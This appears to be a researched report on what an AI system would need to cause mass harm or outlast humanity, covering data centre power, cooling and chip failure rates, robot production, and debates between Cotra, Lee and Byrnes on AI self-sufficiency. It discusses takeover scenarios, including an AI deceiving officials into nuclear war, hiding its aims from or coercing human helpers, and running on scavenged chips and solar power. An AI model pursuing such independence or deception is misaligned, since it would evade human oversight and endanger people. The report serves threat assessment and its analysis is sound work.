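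Bengio and colleagues judged early in 2026 that existing AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the abilities that would have to improve: long-term planning, concealment, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that some of these have since improved, but the agents involved gained no power over people outside the computers they entered.

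### Which levels of harm need people or robots

An AI can cause costly disruption without human helpers or robots. Attacks on computers alone have stopped factories and spoiled food in hundreds of shops. The helpers an AI could hire would add little to the damage.

Mass casualties probably don't require helpers either. A long blackout in a cold winter or the failure of every hospital in a region could kill more than 1,000 people, though no known cyberattack has killed close to that many. Helpers would make other methods possible, including ones that use materials no computer controls.

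The answer is less clear for a collapse lasting months. An AI could in principle start one by destroying many large transformers, but crews would begin repairs on the first day. People or robots on the ground could obstruct those crews, which would make a long collapse much easier to sustain. Officials could also cause a long collapse without knowing they were helping an AI, if it deceived them into starting a nuclear war.

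According to both RAND and the Observatory, an AI would need people or robots to cause extinction. Some survivors would be beyond the reach of any hijacked machine, so people or robots would have to find them or make the whole planet uninhabitable. People who understood the plan would have reason to refuse, because they would be helping to kill themselves and their families. The AI would have to hide its purpose from nearly all its human helpers, possibly for decades, or hold so much power that they saw no point in refusing. Robots would have no such reason to refuse, but the AI would need a great many of them, and they would have to be able to repair one another.

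## What an AI system needs to keep running

An AI system needs electricity and cooling to run, and it needs a network connection to affect anything outside its building. Over months and years it also needs spare parts and eventually new chips. A computer without backup power stops a fraction of a second after losing electricity, but existing data centres could keep running for years even if every chip factory in the world closed.

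### Electricity

The power supply inside a computer stores enough energy for only a few hundredths of a second, so data centres put batteries between the grid and the computers. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the usual designs. Some data centres have central batteries that each support 2 to 5 megawatts of equipment, and some put a small battery in every rack. Others use a flywheel, a heavy spinning wheel whose momentum drives a generator while a diesel engine starts.

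According to NERC, the batteries in these devices last only through a brief disturbance or, if the grid fails completely, until a backup generator starts. Starting the generator usually takes minutes at most.

The data centre then runs on diesel generators. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, grades their reliability in four tiers. A Tier III site, the second-highest grade, needs enough generator fuel for at least 12 hours, according to POWER Magazine. Many operators store enough for a day or two. The fuel usually runs out before the generators have to stop. Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) quotes the Institute's rule that generators at the top two tiers must have no limit on consecutive running hours.

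Fuel deliveries can keep the generators running, but a site drawing one gigawatt would need about 200 road tankers a day, at 30,000 litres per tanker. A big diesel generator burns about a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the site would burn 250,000 litres an hour. In a regional blackout, hospitals, water companies and phone networks would also be trying to buy diesel, and the depots would need electricity to pump it.

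AI sites may also have less backup than a bank's data centre. The Uptime Institute points out that AI training can tolerate the failure of individual machines because no customer is waiting for the result, so it needs less backup cooling. A company could reason the same way about generators and buy fewer.

### Cooling, connections and parts

Cooling can fail before the fuel runs out. When the grid fails, the chillers, pumps and air-handling units stop almost at once, according to the trade magazine Engineered Systems. The batteries keep the computers running, and the computers keep producing heat that nothing removes. In the magazine's example of a restart, the cooling system takes eight and a half minutes to regain full capacity. How hot the room gets in the meantime depends mainly on how tightly the computers are packed.

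Some data centres keep a tank of chilled water, which the engineering consultancy Cundall says slows the rise in temperature while the chillers restart. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the company's latest AI systems, called Rubin, are cooled entirely by liquid and have no fans. They can use coolant as warm as 45°C, which makes it easier to shed heat without chillers, but the pumps still have to run. AI chips slow down or switch themselves off when they get too hot, so a cooling failure normally stops the calculations without destroying the chips or the weights.

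If a data centre's external network cables fail, its computers can keep running, but the AI cannot reach anything outside the building. For an AI that acts only through computers, this has much the same effect as a power cut until someone restores the connection. Large sites usually have cables along several routes to make this unlikely.

Connections inside the building matter most for training, in which thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link lasts five years on average. At that rate, with 100,000 links, the first would fail after about 26 minutes, and one failed link can halt the whole job.

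Other parts fail often too. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers (the computers that house the chips), and hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Meta removes the faulty server and moves its work to another, which works only while there are spares.

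New chips are the least urgent need. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke cites the head of AWS, who claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which NVIDIA began making in 2020.

| What the site loses | How long it can typically keep computing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power, with no backup | A few hundredths of a second | Energy stored in a computer's power supply |
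| Grid power, with batteries only | Minutes | NERC: batteries last until a generator starts |
| Grid power, with generators | At least 12 hours, or longer with deliveries | POWER Magazine: Tier III fuel requirement |
| Cooling | Minutes | Engineered Systems: a restart takes 8.5 minutes |
| Outside network connections | As long as power lasts, but without contact | Calculations inside the building need no outside link |
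| Spare parts | Months, with fewer working servers over time | Salpekar and colleagues: failures at Meta |
| New chips | Years | Goedecke: A100 servers still in use |

### Generating power on site

A data centre with its own power station can keep running when the public grid fails, but the station needs fuel, most often natural gas. Gas usually arrives by pipeline as the station burns it, so the site needs no tankers but often stores little fuel. If the pipeline fails, the gas already in it may last a few hours.

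The gas supply can also depend on the grid. In the Texas storm of 2021, some gas facilities lost power. A data centre that relied on those facilities to fuel its own turbines could have run short of gas even if it had no grid connection.

On-site gas still makes a data centre more robust if it adds to the other power supplies. A site with gas turbines, a grid connection and diesel tanks can lose any two of them and keep running for at least some time. A site that builds turbines because it cannot get a grid connection depends mainly on its gas supply instead of the grid.

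Some power sources need fuel far less often. A nuclear reactor typically runs for 18 to 24 months before refuelling, although it needs trained operators at all hours. Solar panels need no fuel, but to run through the night, a one-gigawatt site would need more than ten gigawatt-hours of battery storage and enough panels to charge the batteries during the day. These sources can make interrupted fuel deliveries much less dangerous to the data centre, but failed parts such as coolant pumps would still need replacing.

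### When data centres left the grid together

On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia switched to backup power after a fault on a single power line. It was the largest such event in the history of PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington DC.

At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure took the line out of service. The grid's protection worked as intended. The data centres' own control systems, rather than the local power company, disconnected them after detecting the disturbance. This removed 2,970 megawatts of demand. The sudden drop pushed up the grid's voltage, which caused data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect.

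The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, but PJM puts the total at about 3,800, close to the 3,779-megawatt fall in overall demand on its grid. That was almost 4% of demand at the time. *Large Load Risk* gives roughly 3,000 megawatts, probably because Henry counted only the first wave. Operators quickly told power stations to produce less, and PJM brought supply and demand back within the permitted limits in nine minutes.

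High voltage had also spread the blackout in Spain and Portugal the year before, by causing power stations to disconnect. In Virginia, data centres disconnected instead, which left PJM with too much power rather than too little. PJM's grid is also much larger than Spain's, so it could absorb the shock more easily.

An earlier event, in July 2024, showed that data centres can run for hours without the grid. A failed component on a power line caused six brief faults in 82 seconds. Many data centres switched to backup power after three disturbances within a minute and stayed on it until somebody reconnected them by hand. NERC found that about 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours.

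These events also show that the grid depends on data centres behaving predictably. Grid operators have always planned for a large power station to fail, but not to suddenly lose thousands of megawatts of demand. The solution under discussion is a "ride-through" requirement that data centres stay connected during small disturbances. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM filed separate proposals with the US federal energy regulator in November 2026. PJM's ride-through rules would aim to prevent a repeat of the July event, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

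The grid may even need the data centres' generators. In October 2026, with several power stations shut for maintenance during unusually warm weather, the US government authorised PJM to call on backup generators as a last resort. The government estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. This is more than nine times the demand that left PJM's grid in July. But a data centre that burns diesel to help the grid has less left if the grid still fails.

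### Large sites and small machines

Most large-scale computing happens in relatively few places. A Harvard-led study found that 403 of the largest US data centres, known as hyperscale sites, used about 82 terawatt-hours of electricity in a year, according to The Vanguard USA. That is an average of about 9.4 gigawatts in total, or 23 megawatts per site. Companies are now planning 5-gigawatt sites, each of which would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year at full power, more than half as much as all 403 together.

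Many of the sites are also close together. Loudoun County in Virginia alone has more than 200 data centres, according to The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*. That is why one faulty power line could affect so many of them.

Building data centres close together helps with training, because distance slows the exchange of results between chips. Salpekar and colleagues report that in Meta's network, a message between chips in neighbouring buildings takes 30 times as long as one between chips in the same rack. A cluster of about 100,000 GPUs is too large for one building, so Meta spreads it over several nearby ones. These buildings may share a grid connection, a gas pipeline and a water supply.

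Smaller AI hardware is much more widespread. In early 2024 NVIDIA counted more than 100 million PCs with its RTX graphics chips, which can run small AI models. Fortune (2025) quotes a note by the financial research firm Yardeni Research about networks that run AI on unused chips in homes, offices, universities and cryptocurrency-mining servers. The firm thought such a network could be slower than a data centre but would cope better when some of its computers failed. It could not find out how many chips people already link this way.

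A hundred million home computers are less suited to running a large model than a data centre with the same total computing power. A high-end gaming card has perhaps 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, so a large model would have to be split among many cards. The computers would then have to pass data over home internet connections for every word the model produced, and their owners might switch them off at any time. They are better suited to running many small models independently.

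### One copy and a training run

A company needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train it. Meta trained its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips over 54 days, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). One server with eight H100s can run the finished model if each weight takes up one byte. The weights then fill 405 gigabytes. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so eight have 640 gigabytes, enough for the weights and some working data.

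Larger models need more GPUs. One of the Meta models that Salpekar and colleagues mention has 2 trillion weights. At one byte each, these would fill 2,000 gigabytes and need at least 25 H100s, or four servers in practice. A cluster of 98,000 GPUs could run about 3,000 copies of the model at once, and each copy can usually work on many tasks at the same time.

An AI system could therefore lose nearly all its chips and still run, though with fewer copies and less work done. It would lose the ability to train a successor much sooner. Faults also disrupt training far more, because one failed chip may force tens of thousands to stop, while a fault in one running copy doesn't affect the others. Salpekar and colleagues estimated that a 100,000-GPU training job would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, leaving 44% of the time for useful work. Meta's new method raised this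 to 80% by letting most chips continue while a failed group restarts.

One copy also needs little electricity. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, which a large household generator can supply. At around 0.35 litres of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a 1,000-litre tank would last almost 12 days, though powering the cooling would shorten that somewhat. A gigawatt site would use the same amount of fuel in about 15 seconds.

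Copies in several regions can survive a local outage because they run independently. If a blackout stops the copy in Virginia, a copy in Oregon keeps running from the weights on its own disks. It can continue the Virginia copy's task only if the records of that task are also stored outside Virginia. The Oregon copy has to be in place before the outage, because sending 405 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes 54 minutes, and sending 2,000 gigabytes takes about four and a half hours, which is longer than backup batteries last.

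Two distant sites can still fail together if they share a power grid or faulty software. The mainland United States has three largely separate grids, covering the east, the west and most of Texas, and the 2003 blackout spread through much of the eastern one. A similar blackout could affect copies of an AI system in both Virginia and Ohio, but not copies in Oregon, which is on the western grid. Faulty software can cause sites on different grids to fail together, as it did in the Azure outage of October 2025.

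### How fast chips fail

Suppose that nobody replaces failed chips and that the working ones fail at a constant yearly rate f. After t years the surviving fraction is

e^(−ft)

where e is about 2.718. The number of failures falls over time because fewer chips are left to fail. If f is 0.09, the fraction is e^(−0.09), or 91%, after one year and e^(−0.45), or 64%, after five.

The rate of 0.09 comes from the Llama 3 training run, which had 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. That is 220 faults among 16,384 chips in 54 days, an annual rate of about 9%.

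More recent data from Meta suggest a lower rate. In the job with about 32,000 GPUs, 214 of the 678 interruptions came from the GPUs or their memory. At 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and assuming eight GPUs per server, f is about 0.033. At that rate, 97% of chips would survive one year and 85% would survive five.

Both rates count interruptions, which do not always mean a dead chip. *Leto* (2026) cites data from the Chinese company ByteDance, where restarting training on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting resolved 73%. A few bad machines can also cause many interruptions. Engineers at Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by corrupted calculations to seven servers.

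At a site without repairs, a failed disk or network card can also stop a server whose eight chips all work. In the Meta job, hardware caused about 0.65 interruptions per server per year. If restarts resolved 73% of these and the rest stopped the server permanently, f for whole servers would be about 0.18. If restarts resolved only 22.7%, f would be about 0.51.

| Assumption | Yearly rate f | Working after 1 year | Working after 5 years |
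|---|---|---|---|
| Chip faults at the newer Meta rate | 0.033 | 97% | 85% |
| Chip faults at the Llama 3 rate | 0.09 | 91% | 64% |
| Server faults, 73% resolved by restarting | 0.18 | 84% | 41% |
| Server faults, 22.7% resolved by restarting | 0.51 | 60% | 8% |

The server figures are rough because they apply restart rates from other companies to Meta's hardware, and some servers could continue with one part disabled. But they are similar to the monthly hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% that IBM reported for its AI systems, cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026). If those rates refer to servers, they correspond to an f of 0.24 to 0.60. IBM also found that many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. A site without technicians could therefore lose most of its capacity within a few years while most of its chips still worked.

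The formula also assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. The best long-term evidence on this comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* analysed more than 100,000 years of combined GPU use and found that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat.

Goedecke looked at the study's results for the best-cooled sections of Titan, where more than 95% of GPUs survived for three years. If the failure rate were constant, about 90% would survive for six. More than 90% did in the coolest positions, but only a little over 60% did in the warmest, so failures there must have become much more frequent with age.

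*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) reports that memory failures in Titan's older GPUs clustered at two ages, which may mean that early and late failures have different causes. Staff maintained Titan and had to rework its GPUs three times, so its survival figures are too optimistic for an unattended machine.

Modern AI chips may age differently. According to *Leto*, one study found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip in the H100 as in the older A100, possibly because the H100 had more memory. But Goedecke traced a popular claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" to an anonymous source quoted in a social media post. Companies often retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that when electricity is scarce, a data centre can earn more by using its power for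 newer, more efficient chips. An AI system concerned only with staying in operation would not have this reason to discard old chips.

For an isolated data centre, fuel matters much more than chip lifespans, because an AI system stops as soon as it loses anything it can't run without. At an annual failure rate of 9% (f = 0.09), a site with 100,000 chips and 12 hours of diesel would lose about 12 chips before the fuel ran out and the rest stopped together. A second tank would add another 12 hours, but chips that lasted twice as long would not extend the running time. Chip and server failures become the limit only if power and cooling can continue for months or years, for example at a site beside a hydroelectric dam whose turbines and pumps people still maintain.

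## How long until AI could run without people

A data centre powered by a hydroelectric dam could run for longer than one relying on stored diesel, but people would still have to clear debris from the dam's water intakes and replace its worn bearings. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra defined self-sufficient AI in Planned Obsolescence as AI systems that, with the chips, power plants and robots supporting them, could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

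An AI would not meet this definition through intelligence alone. If it knew how to run a power station but nobody had built the robots it needed, it would lose power soon after the operators died. Cotra expects only a short delay between AI gaining the necessary abilities and the industry using them. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold the AI industry back for more than a couple of years.

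### Staying on, replacing parts and growing

An AI needs people's daily work at power stations and data centres to keep running. Workers balance supply and demand on the grid, push coal onto conveyors with bulldozers, keep gas pipelines under pressure and repair power lines after storms. In data centres, technicians replace failed pumps and servers.

Replacing worn parts involves far more people, because somebody has to make the replacements. A new pump needs a factory, the factory needs metal and machine tools, and lorries have to carry all of it over roads that also need repair. Robots that took over this work would wear out too. A warehouse of spares could delay the problem for years, but only for the parts it stocked.

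An AI population could at first grow by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once it ran out of these improvements, it would need more chips. People now mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into them, and put up the buildings and power stations that the chips need. Cotra adds that an AI population growing for a long time would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with its own pollution, and protect itself from geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the sun and can damage power grids.

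Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, lists 21 technologies that AI would need and concludes that full independence without human help would probably take more than a century. The estimate comes from asking versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate the difficulty of each technology. In four of the five rounds, the difficulty ratings rose as human help fell, and self-replication and acquiring resources were among the hardest items. In the fifth, every technology was rated harder with human help than without it. Yamakawa warns against trusting these predictions much, and the list of technologies is more useful than the dates.

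### Two forecasts

In 2026, Asterisk magazine published *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and has covered robots for years. They use the same definition of self-sufficient AI but reach very different dates. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, puts his median at fifty years, and thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

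Lee's main reason is his experience of how slowly earlier robots spread. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still uncommon, which he blames on some combination of engineering work, human labour for repairs and thin profits. Self-driving taxis followed a similar course. Ten years ago their software already handled 99% of situations, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

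Part of the gap comes from disagreement over whether AI could become self-sufficient without ordinary robots. Cotra thinks that AI systems far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. He compares the human body to a bird. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in some ways, but they are nowhere near building one that can land on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird.

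Nobody has evidence that could settle how fast a superintelligence would invent such machines. The evidence is better for the rest of the disagreement, which concerns humanoid robots, chip plants and the pace of manufacturing.

### Hands and durability

Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited mainly by the software that controls them. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick up an object without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, whereas Lee imagines a prototype robot that runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days.

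The hardware has improved on some of these points. International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) describes a robot from the American company Figure AI with fingertip sensors that detect forces of three grams. It also describes robots from two other companies that run for four hours on a battery. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a small humanoid for as little as $4,900, according to Banyan Hill's *Here’s What’s Holding the $38B Robot Boom Back* (2026).

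Figure's robots also spent 11 months at a BMW car plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 robot hours. That is about 72 parts an hour, a respectable pace for a repetitive job, but a person working 40 hours a week would have worked about 1,900 hours in that period. The published figures don't include the number of robots or how often they broke down, so the trial provides little evidence about their durability.

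Humanoid robots still have trouble with unfamiliar objects. Banyan Hill, an investment newsletter and not the strongest source, reports that they can still fail to pick up a loose cable or align a connector, which are basic movements in repairing a data centre. It also reports that 1X has people take over its household robot by remote control when its software cannot handle a task.

Remote control is a useful test of Cotra's view. If a person can complete a task through a robot's cameras and hands, the robot's hardware is good enough for that task and only the software is missing. Companies rely on remote operators for difficult household jobs, which supports her view, at least for those jobs. It doesn't show that the same hands could rebuild a pump or would last for years.

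### Know-how in chip plants

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because much of the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody has written down. For example, a technician in Taiwan may know that one particular machine needs certain settings to avoid a certain fault.

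AI Impacts makes the same point about the whole chip supply chain. Engineers pass on much of what they know through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy them. Good robot hands alone would not solve this, because running a chip plant also takes knowledge that very few people have.

Cotra answers that companies may train AI on these tasks before any crisis, because automating them would be profitable. Alternatively, AI may become so good at learning that it could read the manuals, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

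Lee doubts that profit would push companies to automate chip plants fully. He thinks the plants have probably automated most of their routine work already, so replacing the remaining staff would save their salaries without making the plants much faster. Cotra replies that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced ones, can supply. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, points out that a lack of trained workers already makes it hard to build plants elsewhere. If AI could supply the know-how, companies could build more plants, which Lee agrees would be profitable.

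The profit motive looks weaker further up the supply chain, as Collier also noted. Thousands of mines and component makers contribute to a chip plant, and few have as much to gain from automation. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle this work because nobody would build a special machine for each job. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay on what AI would need to replace people, nevertheless treats the chip plants as the main difficulty. In *The Silicon Leash*, a personal blog post, dnhkng estimates that AI will depend on the human-run chip supply for 10 to 20 years or more.

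Figures on factory robots offer only indirect evidence. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, counts 5 million industrial robots in operation. South Korea has the most relative to its workforce, with 1,066 per 10,000 employees, but its factories still employ about nine people for every robot. Cotra would like someone to map how TSMC divides jobs between people and machines, and track how that changes over time. Without that information, neither side can show how much tacit knowledge has moved from workers into software.

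### How fast robots could multiply

Manufacturers made fewer than 2,000 humanoid robots in 2024 and more than 20,000 in 2025 (Wang, 2026, *Humanoid robot production surges*). They shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). Counts differ, and International Business Times gives only 13,317 shipments for 2025, but all show rapid growth. Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

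Cotra thinks that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Lee speaks of 100 million to a billion robots and expects the increase to take 10 to 20 years from the first prototype that has all the abilities of a person. It is possible to work out how much this difference matters. Suppose manufacturers build 50,000 robots in 2026 and double their output every year. After n more years, the total number built is

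50,000 × (2^(n+1) − 1)

The table shows the year in which the total would pass each threshold, with a slower case for comparison.

| Robots built in total | Output doubles every year | Output doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2030 | 2032 |
| 10 million | 2033 | 2038 |
| 100 million | 2036 | 2045 |
| 1 billion | 2040 | 2052 |

Needing 100 million robots instead of one million adds six years in the faster case and 13 in the slower one. The forecasts are about 40 years apart, so most of the gap must come from doubts about whether the robots will be good enough or whether production will keep growing at these rates.

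The market research firm Berg Insight expects humanoid robot shipments to reach 26 million a year by 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). Shipments would have to double about every 19 months from 50,000 in 2026, a rate between the two cases in the table. Such forecasts assume that customers will want the robots, but so far few have found much use for them. Wang reports that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 went into real-world use, though that was up from a few dozen robots the year before. Most of the others went to research, data collection and entertainment. Even the working robots are mainly in small trials, according to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026).

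Customers have mostly bought specialised machines. According to the International Federation of Robotics, companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, about 117,000 of them for transport and logistics. This fits Lee's view that a cheap machine doing 90% of a job, with a person doing the rest, will usually beat a humanoid. Such machines can make a factory far more productive even if they never replace all its workers.

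The totals in the table also leave out breakdowns. If a million robots each ran for a week between failures, they would need 52 million repairs a year. Robots could do those repairs only if each repair took much less than a week of another robot's time. Lee says he would change his mind if reliable, cheap humanoids spread quickly, even if they had poor hands, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. The number and price of robots have since moved towards Cotra's forecast. The published figures on how robots are used support her forecast less, and there are no good figures on reliability.

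### An AI that still needs some people

Cotra also proposes a weaker milestone, in which an AI population depends on a limited number of people who need no expertise. They would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them what to do with their hands. This would remove the need for robot hands, but the AI would still have to have the know-how or work it out.

Lee agrees this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way. They disagree about how many people it would take. Cotra suggests millions of robots could do most of the physical work, leaving the rest to only thousands of people. Lee first guessed tens of millions of people. After Cotra explained how many robots she had in mind, he was less sure of the number but still thought thousands was far too few.

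Part of his argument is that people are needed in many different places. People climb telephone poles to replace cables and crawl under floors to connect them. If an essential material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when a machine jams. Suppose robots did almost everything, but the supply chain had 10,000 sites that each needed one person on hand at all hours. With 40-hour work weeks, that would take about 42,000 people. An AI could reduce the number by using fewer materials or flying workers between sites, but both would slow it down.

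Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running, and Lee agrees. If the number were 20 million and robots took over 99% of the work, 200,000 people would still be needed. Reducing that to 2,000 would require automating 99.99%. Lee used the same two percentages for self-driving cars, where the last improvement took far longer than early progress suggested.

The number of workers an AI needs matters because a small workforce is easier to control. Tens of millions of people in many countries would be hard to threaten or deceive at once. Cotra points out that if a few thousand were enough, an AI might manage with people it had coerced or who had joined it willingly. It could then survive a disaster that killed nearly everyone else, long before it met the full definition of self-sufficiency.

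There may also be a period when nobody knows whether AI has reached the milestone. Cotra expects a time when robots do most of the work, people do odd tasks, and it is unclear how hard those people would be to replace.

### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

Cotra and Lee picture the robot route as something like the present industrial economy, with millions of machines. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, that AI could start from much less. He asked readers to imagine that everyone on Earth has died and one AI remains, as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots remotely.

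The robots search nearby houses for graphics chips and solar panels. Each chip and panel they bring back can run another copy of the AI. The robots also build others from scavenged parts and repair each other. Byrnes argues that solar panels last 30 years, that graphics chips can last for decades with careful cooling, and that the world's houses and data centres contain hundreds of millions of them. For about $20,000, students have built remotely operated robots that can cook a meal despite having no fingers.

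The AI would eventually have to make new chips, and Byrnes thinks this would be much simpler than it looks. Today's plants print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using some of the most complicated machines ever built. Electron beams can draw even finer patterns with equipment that is far easier to make, but they are much too slow for commercial chipmaking. An AI with no competitors could accept the slow pace and fill square kilometres of warehouses with these machines.

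Another participant in the discussion replied that power and logistics would fail first. They expected the grid to collapse within days and generators to break down within weeks or months, leaving the AI no electricity to build anything. Byrnes pointed out that he had chosen a solar panel so that the AI would not need a grid. The participant had missed this and conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

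The AI would probably need more than one solar panel, though. The eight-chip server that can run Llama 3 draws up to 10 kilowatts, or 240 kilowatt-hours a day if it runs around the clock. A 400-watt panel in a sunny place produces about 2 kilowatt-hours a day, so the AI would need roughly 120 panels, plus batteries for the night. Perhaps 25 panels would be enough if it ran only during the brightest hours. Byrnes expects future AI to need much less computing, perhaps one chip for a mind equal to a person's. Either way, a few streets of houses with solar roofs would have enough panels.

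### How long power would last without people

The writer Gwern Branwen argues that much more than solar power would survive. He thinks nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run by themselves for weeks or months. He adds that AIs could prepare by storing energy or building their own power stations, that they could manage the grid through hijacked devices and robots to keep it from crashing, and that they would need only one working site to rebuild from.

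The most detailed estimates come from *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a serious answer to a question a reader asked the newspaper column The Straight Dope in 2004. Una, the engineer who answered, had spent months in power station control rooms. The table gives Una's estimates for a sudden disaster and for one that leaves operators time to prepare.

| Power station | Nobody at the controls | Operators prepare and some remain |
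|---|---|---|
| Coal | Many stop within 12 to 18 hours | 45 to 60 days of coal, or six months or more at reduced output |
| Natural gas | 1 to 3 days, until pipelines lose pressure | Uncertain, because wells and pipelines need constant attention |
| Nuclear | Perhaps a few days to a week | A year or more, until refuelling |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Until an essential part fails |

If nobody is operating the plants, Gwern's figure is plausible for some dams but looks too high for nuclear plants. The grid would fail before the plants that can run longest unattended, because each station that stops makes the others less stable. Una expected most of the United States and Canada to lose power within 24 hours, and only a few abandoned sites to still have it after a week. These are one engineer's judgements, and power stations have shifted since 2004, with much less coal and more gas.

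The second column is closer to Gwern's scenario. Una found that a coal plant needs an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. An AI connected to the control room could answer many of those alarms itself and cut off cities that no longer needed electricity, which would remove one reason for the rapid collapse. But it would need robots on site to push coal onto a conveyor or replace a leaking seal, so the longer times in the table would still depend on them.

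Communications would fail quickly too. According to Practical Engineering (2022), backup batteries at most telecommunications sites last 4 to 8 hours, and generators at critical sites can extend that beyond 24 to 48 hours. AIs in different cities would soon lose contact with each other unless they had prepared their own links. An AI that controlled robots over a local radio connection would not need the public network.

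The grids most likely to keep running without people are microgrids, which supply a group of buildings and can disconnect from the main grid. According to National Geographic, a well-designed microgrid with solar panels, wind turbines, storage and automatic controls could keep supplying power with little human attention. This supports Byrnes, but only on electricity. For at least a few years, repairs would be a bigger problem than power for an AI that owned such a site.

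### What the two robots would have to do

The outcome of Byrnes's thought experiment depends mostly on whether the robots can replace themselves before they wear out. Suppose a robot does T hours of useful work, including after repairs, before it breaks for good, and that finding the parts for a new robot and building it takes B hours of robot work, on top of the robots' other work. The number of robots can grow only if T is greater than B.

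If T were 2,000 hours and B were 500, each robot could build as many as four others. If the figures were reversed, two robots would have 1,000 hours of work between them and would fail halfway through building a third. The AI would then have a house full of working chips but no way to repair a broken cable. Starting with 20,000 robots would give it more time and more spare parts, but the robots would still eventually have to build replacements as fast as they failed.

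Great intelligence would help by lowering B, since a clever designer could make a simple robot out of common parts. It might also raise T, for example by having the robots move slowly to reduce wear on their motors. How much it could change either depends on how well the robots can use their hands, as in the dispute between Cotra and Lee. Lee's factory would repair a broken elbow motor with tools and spare parts from other factories, while Byrnes's robots would have to repair it in a garage.

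If the robots passed this test, the AI could run on scavenged chips for years, and probably longer if it kept most of them in storage. Lee estimates that restarting the chip industry might take decades, but that delay would be less of an obstacle if the AI could keep running while it learned to make new chips. However, no robot is known to have built a working copy of itself from scavenged parts, so nobody has measured B, and the short factory trials so far show little about T.

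## Would an attack on infrastructure disable the attacker?

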